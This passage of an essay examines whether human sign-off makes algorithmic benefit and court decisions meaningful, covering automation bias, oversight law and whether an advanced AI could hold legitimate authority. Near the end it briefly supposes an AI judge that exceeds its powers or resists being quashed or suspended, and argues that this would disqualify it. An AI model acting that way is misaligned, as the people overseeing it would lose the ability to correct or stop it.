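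Unlike the clerk, who has no permission to depart from the rules, a benefits officer may have full permission and still change nothing, because she has 200 files to clear by Friday or can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Her job description would class her with a trial judge, but in practice she may be closer to the clerk.

It is sometimes worth having a person deliver a machine's decision. Many people think a doctor should be the one to tell patients they are dying, even if a machine made the prognosis. A claimant might prefer to hear bad news from a kind officer, who could still tell her that software made the decision. If he lets her think he made it, she may spend the interview trying to persuade him and never ask for a proper appeal. Voters also can't decide whether they want software to judge disability claims if they believe people are doing it.

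### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, since at least the 1990s. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on their work to describe two forms of it. People overlook a danger because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice despite contradictory evidence in front of them. For example, police in London who used a live facial recognition system judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

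Training and instructions to double-check do not remove people's bias toward accepting a machine's recommendation. Explanations do not remove it either, and they can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. This is especially worrying with language models, which can write a fluent reason for almost any result.

Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Participants were more willing to rely on an algorithm if they could adjust its answers, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. A government that adds a reviewer to win public confidence could likewise succeed but get worse decisions.

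A reviewer's place in the process limits what she can notice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish systems that consult a person once, at the end, from systems in which person and machine go back and forth. An officer consulted at the end answers one question already framed by the machine, such as whether to approve a refusal. If the machine's summary leaves out the four rests that the woman needed to walk 200 metres, the officer won't learn about them, however carefully she reads it.

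### What 30 overrides achieve

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 30 of its recommendations, and half of her overrides are right.

| | Machine was right | Machine was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 885 | 85 | 970 |
| Reviewer overrides | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

She removes 15 errors and adds 15, so 100 remain. If she had picked 30 files at random, only about three of the overrides would have been right, so she is five times better than chance at finding the machine's mistakes. But an override reduces the number of errors on average only if the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. In general, if she overrides *r* files and a share *p* of her overrides are right, the number of errors falls by *r*(2*p* − 1). With 30 overrides, 82 errors would remain if 80% of them were right, and 112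 if 30% were right.

Her work does change who gets the wrong result, because she corrects 15 decisions and makes 15 others wrong. It could also change the kind of error. If the office let her overturn refusals but not awards, her overrides would pay 15 people who qualify and 15 who don't. Anyone who thinks wrongly refusing a disabled person is worse than wrongly paying someone else should regard that as an improvement, even though the total number of errors is the same.

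An officer's name is now on 85 of the machine's mistaken recommendations, so anyone who reads those files later will assume that a person considered them and agreed.

### What happens in real offices

Most of the research on deployed systems comes from American criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this work in *Man and Machine* and found that judges often override the machine's recommendations, which have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They explain that it is hard to say whether the overrides are good, because a judge may be responding to something the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, or may be swayed by tiredness or the defendant's manner. Researchers have little evidence about which is more common.

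The closest test of this is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024). A judge saw a risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of bail cases. The judge followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but seeing them did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. The algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge, so the judge was contributing something to the decisions.

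Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that after Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform bail, judges overrode its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool widened the racial gap in releases without increasing the number of people released.

Welfare clerks seem to overrule software much less often than judges do. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the campaign group Panoptykon they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Status may explain part of the difference, since clerks, unlike judges, have managers to answer to if they ignore a score.

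Reviewers do better when they have information of their own. Green notes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect, overrode many of the tool's errors. They had the details of the reports as well as the score.

Whether a signature is enough also depends on how long the signer spends on the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but it is harder to say how much time would be enough. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes on a request for a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant has not responded. Four minutes may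 be enough to check that the papers are in order, but not to decide how ill someone is.

In that study's simulation, volunteers had ten minutes for each case, and the website marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied. That default is reasonable in an experiment, but in a busy office it would lead to approvals of cases that officials had not had time to check fully.

A careful reviewer would seldom disagree with a very accurate machine, so a low override rate does not prove that the sign-off is nominal, although some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A quota for overrides would make things worse. An officer who met it by overriding 30 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would raise the number of errors from 100 to about 124. A better test would be to slip in some files with recommendations known to be wrong and count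 how many the officer catches, as airports test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans. The reviewer in the example would catch 15 in every 100.

### Who takes the blame

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since police said she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

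*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it, and so protects the system.

The benefits officer who signed 85 wrong results is in the same position. If one of those claimants dies in an unheated flat, an inquiry will ask why the officer approved the refusal, but may never ask why the minister gave her four minutes to read the file. Green argues that oversight rules systematically move responsibility from the leaders who design a system to frontline staff with much less power.

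Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks the arrangement cannot be repaired. He argues that if an office had enough people to review every decision well enough to justify it as their own, those people could have made the decisions themselves. This is close to true of judging whether an illness is severe enough, because the officer has to read what the machine read before she knows whether it was right. It is not true of tasks like finding a missing payslip, which takes much longer than confirming that someone else has found the right one.

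### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading, under which one human signature would be enough to avoid the restriction. Their guidance, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, says oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

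The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another gap in December 2023, when it decided *SCHUFA*. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber 2024) identifies this as the first Article 22 case to come before the Court. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had computed how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a bank then refused her the loan. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that computing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise the two companies could divide the work so that the applicant lost her protection. By the same reasoning, software that scores disability claims has already made the decision if officers nearly always follow the score. The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance is enough. It would presumably cover officers who followed 99% of scores, but might not cover a judge who followed 70%.

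Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that, in UK law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and organisations may also have to provide it afterwards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the old Article 22 with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Ministers may later define that phrase by regulation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for the definition. The Act permits more automated decisions, provided people can make their case, contest the result and have a human intervene. It is stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, including the health records that a disability claim depends on.

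Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in courts and welfare offices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, given how poorly training works. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight. The Article 14 duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for systems like those in courts and welfare offices and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

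The leading American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing. Judges may not treat a score as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Green thinks the court put too much trust in judges' ability to correct the tool's mistakes. He cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. The rule is also easy to satisfy on paper, because a judge who based her decision on the score can still list the offender's previous convictions as her reasons.

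Some courts do not accept a judge's signature as enough. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy that bars the state's district judges from using AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment, even if they sign the result themselves. The policy also requires courts to record each use of AI, which is sensible because a signed judgment does not show whether a chatbot wrote the first draft.

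### How the arguments fare

Lawmakers often notice that machines lack some human ability, add a human, and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists that engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They also point out that a human might have jobs other than correcting errors, such as protecting people's dignity, being someone to hold responsible, and slowing the process down. A signature may therefore still be useful even if the signer's overrides don't improve the decisions.

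An officer's signature does not help a claimant who wants reasons, however. If the letter accurately explains how the software decided the claim, the officer's name adds no information. If the officer writes her own reasons for a result she did not reach, the letter misstates how the claim was decided. The signature may even deprive the claimant of the right to an explanation recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because that right applies only when a decision is solely automated. The claimant could therefore learn more from a refusal that the office admitted was automatic.

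The argument from standing to blame gives more support to the view that a signature is enough. Like Judge Joe, a judge who signs a three-year sentence without weighing it can still condemn the burglar on the community's behalf, although she can't explain why he got three years instead of two.

Susienka asks for more than this in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that when a court sends someone to prison for life, the person who makes the decision and tells him should appreciate what it will do to his particular life. He is owed this as a form of respect, even if a machine would have reached the same result. She adds that officials who hand over such decisions lose some of their capacity for judgement. A nominal sign-off meets only half of her requirement, because the person who announces the sentence has not decided it. Having to face the man may still count for something, but a judge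 who can tell herself that the system recommended the sentence has an excuse she would lack if she had chosen it herself.

An officer who merely signs a file has not tried to understand the person in it, so a signature does not satisfy the argument from empathy. The argument supports real review of fewer cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two good reasons for letting a human override a machine: errors in the data and unusual facts. An officer with 50 hours would do far more good by spending an hour on each of the 50 claimants with unusual records than by spending three minutes on each of 1,000 claimants.

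Sign-off can make inequality worse. It does not check the minister who sets the threshold, and the few overrides may depend on whether an officer likes the claimant, as the Kentucky figures suggest. The claimant would then be subject to both the software and the officer's favour. Nominal sign-off also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. If judges think hard about company disputes but sign whatever the software recommends for evicted tenants, the records will list a human judge in both kinds of case.

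Democratic accountability requires someone to answer for the decision, and formally that is the officer who signs it. In practice, she may take blame that belongs to the minister and the supplier. But she could still be a useful witness against a minister who secretly doubled the number of refusals, if she had seen enough files to know what was normal.

All these complaints also apply to humans who approve other humans' recommendations. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* discusses research by Dhami and Ayton, which found that a simple decision tree with only a few cues could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. If one of those cues is what the prosecutor asked for, some defendants are getting only a nominal review of the prosecutor's request, even with no machine involved.

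### What a name on the file is good for

A signature can be more than a formality if it carries a legal duty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Under the federal rules, lawyers who sign a brief certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry. That rule works because lawyers can easily look up the cases they cite and can be penalized if they don't. A similar duty would work less well for an officer with 200 files to sign, who could also be penalized but wouldn't have time to check them.

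Knowing who signed a decision is less useful for a lawsuit than it seems. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and a claimant who wants compensation for a wrongful refusal will normally pursue the department, which has the money. The name is more useful in an inquiry, where investigators can ask what the officer saw and when.

The best argument for a human signature is that some laws recognise a decision only if a person has made it. An Australian taxpayer called Pintarich received a computer-generated letter from the tax office stating a lump sum that would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, and the office then demanded more interest. In 2018, a majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision to waive the remaining interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so the office was not bound by it.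 If an officer had considered his case and signed the letter, Pintarich could have held the office to it.

A legislature can solve this problem without requiring a human signature, as the UK Parliament did in the Social Security Act 1998. A claimant can appeal against a computer's decision on benefits just as she could against a caseworker's, and for that she needs a tribunal that can look at the facts again.

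### Whether the right has failed

Green would stop treating human review as a cure for a bad algorithm. Before using a system, an agency would have to publish evidence that the software is suitable and that its reviewers catch errors, and then get the public's approval. Crootof and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine together, and they draw lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A welfare office that followed this advice would have to show how many planted errors its officers caught before counting their signatures as a safeguard.

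Jeremias Adams-Prassl goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He considers several purposes of the right, including ensuring accurate decisions and protecting dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He argues that the law should instead protect human agency by involving people before, after and "above" the loop as well as in it. For example, people might decide beforehand whether to automate disability claims at all, hear appeals afterwards, and supervise the whole system.

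Adams-Prassl is persuasive about accuracy. But an office can satisfy the current right by having an officer spend four minutes on a case and sign it. Few people have received a human decision that way, so the right's record is little evidence of what would happen if the law required the officer to decide the case herself. Susienka still wants such a right for at least some high-stakes decisions, with the public debating which ones. Adams-Prassl's alternatives also suit the welfare office better than the criminal court. If the welfare office gets a woman's walking distance wrong, a good appeal can give her most of what she needs. But if a burglar is entitled to have a person judge his crime, human approval of the software before he committed it does nothing to meet that entitlement.

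## Whether an advanced AI system could hold legitimate authority

If an officer's signature adds little to a machine's decision, a state might drop the signature and give the office to the machine. This would give the system its own right to decide, whereas officials who use software, such as a minister who automates benefit claims, keep the authority themselves. To set errors aside, suppose the system decides better than any official.

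### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of legitimate authority is the most favourable to an advanced AI system. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do.

Raz's normal justification thesis holds that an authority is normally legitimate when people comply better with their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. In the English online court, an algorithm already sets the instalments for a man who admits a debt. He has reason to repay the builder who mended his roof, and reason to feed his children. He would probably set the payments too low, and the builder would set them too high. If a system balances these reasons better than he can, it meets Raz's test,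 because he complies better with them by paying what it orders.

The order must rest on reasons that already apply to the two men, so the court may not set a high figure just to finish the case quickly. The order must also replace the debtor's own weighing of those reasons. Suppose his estimate of a fair payment is typically wrong by £40 a month and the system's by £10. If he obeys only when the system's figure looks right to him, he is relying on his own judgement and loses most of the benefit of the system's greater accuracy. Raz leaves open whether a glaring mistake would bind him, such as an order to pay £6,000 a month out of a wage of £2,000.

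The test applies only where making the right decision matters more than making it oneself. A system that chose better spouses than people choose for themselves would still have no authority over whom they marry. The test is better suited to debt repayments, taxes and traffic rules.

Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's theory to government use of AI. He distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A system might be an excellent theoretical authority on what the debtor can afford, as a doctor is on his blood pressure, but it would also need practical authority to bind him.

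Raz's theory supports machine authority less than it seems to. His test compares following the system with judging for yourself, so a human court that judges better than the debtor also passes. Authority also varies from person to person, and a debt adviser who sets fair instalments for a living may have no reason to defer to the system. Raz thinks a political authority must also have effective power, so even a highly capable system in a laboratory has no authority over anyone until a state puts it to use.

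The debtor must also be able to know that the system passes. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and she criticises Raz's theory on this point. A machine has one advantage over a judge here, because independent testers can give it thousands of old cases. They can count how many debtors later default, but no record shows how long it is fair to make a builder wait for his money. If the supplier changes the model, the testers have to start again.

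### Whether a model has views

Raz (1985) argues in *Authority, Law and Morality* that some things cannot have authority, however useful they are. On his account, a directive with authority must express somebody's view of what its subjects should do, or at least be presented as doing so. People must also be able to tell what it requires without reopening the question it was meant to settle. "Pay £60 a month" meets this last requirement, but "Pay what is fair" does not, because a debtor and a builder would still have to work out what is fair.

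It is less clear whose view the £60 expresses. It might be the ministry's, since the ministry has decided that debtors should pay whatever the system computes. Leiter (2010), in *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View*, discusses a similar answer. Some legal systems may count certain rules as law because they are morally sound. A student of Leiter's pointed out that the officials who accept this practice hold the view that sound rules should count. Leiter agreed, but replied that a particular rule could pass the test without expressing anybody's view. Likewise, everybody at the ministry may think that debtors should obey the system without anybody thinking that this man should pay £60. If each order must express somebody's view, that view would have to be the system's.

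Whether a model has views depends on what a view is. If it is a stable pattern of judgement, researchers can test for one. They can check whether the system orders the same sum when they reword the file, treats similar debtors alike, and changes the figure when they point out an unpaid gas bill. Language models do some of this. But the same model will argue for £30 on the debtor's behalf and for £90 on the builder's. A barrister does that too, but she normally also has her own opinion, and it is hard to tell whether a model does. If a view has to be a conscious belief, these tests could never show whether a model has one.

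Raz's reason for the condition fits the less demanding reading. An order can help people follow their reasons only if something has weighed those reasons, which is why nobody thinks a coin has authority. A system that really weighed the rent against the builder's wages would meet this requirement, whether or not it was conscious. If it had not weighed them, people could still consult it as they would a thermometer, but the authority would belong to whoever decided to rely on it.

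### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing what to do doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He calls assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other basis that they can accept.

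In Estlund's view, only reasonable doubts can block a justification of authority, so someone who thinks his own race should rule the others has no veto. An AI system's claim to authority therefore depends on whether people could reasonably doubt its expertise. If it had predicted defaults better than judges for ten years, doubting its predictions would be unreasonable. But a person could accept every prediction and still reasonably doubt its judgment about how long builders should wait to be paid so that debtors can pay for their children's school trips.

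Estlund still cares whether decisions are good. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a coin toss could replace an election, since it gives everyone the same chance of affecting the result. We want voting partly because we expect it to do better than chance. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner merely because he disagrees with the verdict, and the verdict binds him partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. For Estlund, authority belongs to the procedure that decides best among those acceptable from every reasonable point of view. A machine court might one day be such a procedure, and its orders would then bind people even when they were wrong, but a good record alone would not give it authority.

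In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund insisted that his question was not rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a subtler reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who claims only that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others, not that expertise gives anyone that power. On his view, a state might have to remove very bad judges, but a competent judge would not become incompetent because a better machine was available.

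Instrumentalists think good results are enough to make authority legitimate. Arneson (2003), in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, holds that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. If government by machine became feasible and produced better consequences than democracy, the same reasoning would favour the machine.

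In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz objects to Raz that being able to do what an authority does is not enough to have authority, and the same objection applies to AI systems. The family next door might bring up a child better than her parents do, but they have no right to send her to bed. An instrumentalist can reply that children do better when more capable neighbours cannot take over from their parents. Similarly, a state that gave power to whichever system had the best results this year might do badly over a century. This reply supports human government only if it turns out to be more stable and better at correcting mistakes, and the advanced AI system supposed here may be better at both.

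Even then, Arneson's theory would not require the machine to hold the authority. A ministry that always took the machine's advice would get the same results, with the added advantage that it could stop taking the advice. A system that nobody could remove would be the friendly master Sparrow describes, even if it made good decisions.

### Artificial bodies that already hold authority

Parliaments, courts and states hold authority now, and none of them is a human being. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organised groups can be agents, with something like beliefs and aims of their own. One of their reasons is that a group's judgement can differ from its members'. Suppose a tribunal must award a disability benefit if the claimant meets three conditions:

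| | Cannot walk 50 metres repeatedly | Will be ill for at least a year | Has lived in the country long enough | Should get the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Disability specialist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If a tribunal's three members vote on each condition for a benefit and apply the law to the results, the tribunal can award the benefit even though all three think the claimant does not qualify. The tribunal then has a view, and reasons for it, that no member shares. So if Raz's "someone" can be a tribunal, it need not be a human being. A defender of human authority can still reply that the tribunal's members are human.

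In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man. He thought a crowd becomes one person when its members authorise a representative, and that each member then owns the representative's actions. Even a hospital or a bridge could be a person in this sense if an overseer spoke for it. In 2017, New Zealand similarly made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to speak on its behalf. So the law can make almost anything a person. An AI authority would differ from a hospital, bridge or river, however, because it would represent humans rather than be represented by them.

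Human members serve several functions in a group agent. A three-member tribunal forms its judgement from its members' judgements, and a doctor on the tribunal can persuade the other two to change their minds. Members can resign or tell a newspaper what the group is doing. When a company breaks the law, a fine costs its shareholders money, and prosecutors may charge its directors. The members of a court are also subject to the state whose laws they apply.

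A model has no such people inside it. The people who could do these jobs work at the company that trains it and the ministry that uses it. The millions of people whose writing it learned from never authorised it to speak for them, and they cannot argue with one another inside it or vote to change its answer. This weakens the objection that the model is a kind of assembly because it learned from their writing.

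### What the machine might lack

Consciousness is the property people are least likely to agree about. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) argues that only personal and rationally competent beings can issue authoritative orders. Such a being, he says, must be aware of itself and others. It must also care about something, because a being that doesn't feel that some outcomes are better than others can only imitate having aims. These are conditions for any authority, including a tyrant's, so if Himma is right, a machine could not hold even illegitimate authority.

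A chess program, however, pursues checkmate effectively without minding whether it loses. If a system pursued fair instalments just as effectively, the debtor would have the same reasons to follow it, so Himma's argument depends on his claim that an aim has to be felt. No law could make a system conscious, and although engineers might do so, perhaps by accident, they have no agreed test for whether a system is conscious.

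Moral agency is the ability to recognise moral reasons, act on them, and respond when other people object. Stephen Darwall, another critic of Raz, argues that authority is a relation between beings who can make claims on each other and hold each other to account. Ignoring good advice is foolish, but disobeying an authority also wrongs somebody. If the debtor ignores a perfect system, he may be foolish and unfair to the builder, but it sounds odd to say that he wrongs the system.

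It sounds almost as odd to say that he wrongs the judge, who has no personal stake in the £60. He owes obedience to the court, and through it to his fellow citizens. Darwall's point therefore counts much more against a machine with its own authority than against a community that decides through a machine. If moral agency consists in responding well to moral reasons, systems might acquire it gradually. Although a statute could make a system legally responsible, it could not give the system the ability to understand an objection.

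Membership of the community seems easier to confer. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, though this gave the robot nothing to gain or lose under Saudi law. Utah, by contrast, barred its public bodies in 2024 from recognising AI systems as legal persons. Citizenship for AI would also cause problems at elections, because a company could create a million copies of an AI citizen overnight.

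It is also unclear which community a model would join. *Functional and Existential Authorities* (Cyr 2015) examines political authority among people who belong to several collective bodies at once. A woman in Glasgow is subject to both Scottish and British institutions and can vote for both parliaments. A model that decides cases in 50 countries might have no more connection with one than with another. Raz considers whether consent or shared membership must link rulers to the people they rule. On his service conception, legitimacy depends on whether the ruler's orders help people act on their reasons, and an outsider's orders could do that.

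Liability to sanction is the property that lawmakers could most easily provide on paper, by letting a system own money and fining it for misconduct. But fining a company works because people in it mind the loss, and a fine would not work on a system that did not mind. The state could still retrain or withdraw such a system, which would protect the public without punishing anything. So if the purpose of sanctions is to stop bad decisions, a machine need not be punishable. But if an authority must have something to lose, as role-reversibility implies, the machine would need interests of its own, which no statute can create.

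### Hercules and the human judges

Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, has superhuman learning and patience. In a hard case, he looks for the principles that best fit the existing statutes and rulings. If several sets fit well enough, he chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Ordinary judges try to do the same with less time and worse memories.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares judges with language models. Both extend patterns, the judge from precedents and the model from its training data. Where the pattern allows several answers, the judge turns to considerations such as justice and policy, and the model draws on principles its developers tried to instil. Caputo concludes that models are already "acting like judges" rather than merely aiding them. He thinks legal theorists and alignment researchers, who try to make AI conform to human values, can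 therefore learn from one another.

An advanced AI system could probably hold legitimate authority, but resembling a judge would not give it a judge's authority. A precedent binds later courts because the court that decided the case had authority. A model can learn to distinguish binding precedents from the overruled judgments, losing arguments and crime novels in its training data without gaining any authority itself.

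Dworkin makes Hercules a judge in an American jurisdiction who accepts its constitution, and does not derive Hercules's authority from his talent. Dworkin also allows that judges with different moral convictions would interpret the same law differently. A state could therefore build a conservative Hercules or a liberal one, and somebody would need the authority to choose. Caputo raises the same difficulty when he asks whose values should guide a model.

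Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, would also revive the dispute over whether a standard must express someone's view to have authority. Dworkin thinks the law includes principles nobody has ever stated, which a good judge discovers. Raz objects that a standard expressing nobody's judgement cannot have authority. If a machine found an unstated principle running through two centuries of debt cases, Dworkin could treat it as already law, but for Raz it could have authority only if it expressed someone's judgement.

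Even if such a machine helped litigants, human judges would lose standing. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), distinguish this standing, which belongs to the judge's office, from the dignity that everyone has, which technology cannot reduce. A judge maintains that standing partly by reasoning well and explaining her decisions, and they fear that AI would turn her into an overseer of machine outputs. She would look passive if she followed the machine, and defensive or irrational if she rejected its advice. She might also lose what they call collegial pushback, when a respected colleague presses her to think again. They doubt that a program could exert this pressure.

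Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer results would justify some loss of status for judges. They reply that existing tools bring too little benefit to justify that loss. That reply does not apply if the machine decides better than any judge, and a court should not jail more innocent people to protect the standing of its judges. But they also argue that the public suffers when judges lose their standing, because courts help hold a society together. Judges, like caseworkers, would also lose the skill they need to check the machine.

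### How far present systems are from the supposition

There is little evidence yet that any system decides better than every official. Volokh's contest between human and machine opinions would measure how well the opinions persuade experts. Raz's test is whether people act better on their own reasons by following the system, and testers would have to establish this separately for debts, benefits and prison sentences. Patel and colleagues' preliminary finding is that models favour governments and companies more than people do, which is one reason for caution.

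A system that passed Raz's test would also have to keep within its powers, even when exceeding them would do good. A court with power only to set instalments may not sell the debtor's car just because the builder would get his money sooner. A system that can only print a monthly sum has few ways to exceed its powers, but one that could demand bank records and enforce its own orders would have many. When human judges exceed their powers, a higher court can quash the order, and the judge normally accepts this. A machine judge would have to accept it just as reliably, even when it had calculated, perhaps correctly, that its own order was better.

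If a state made an AI system its highest court, no other court could quash its orders. Somebody else would need the authority to suspend it, and the system could not be the judge of whether they had used that authority properly.
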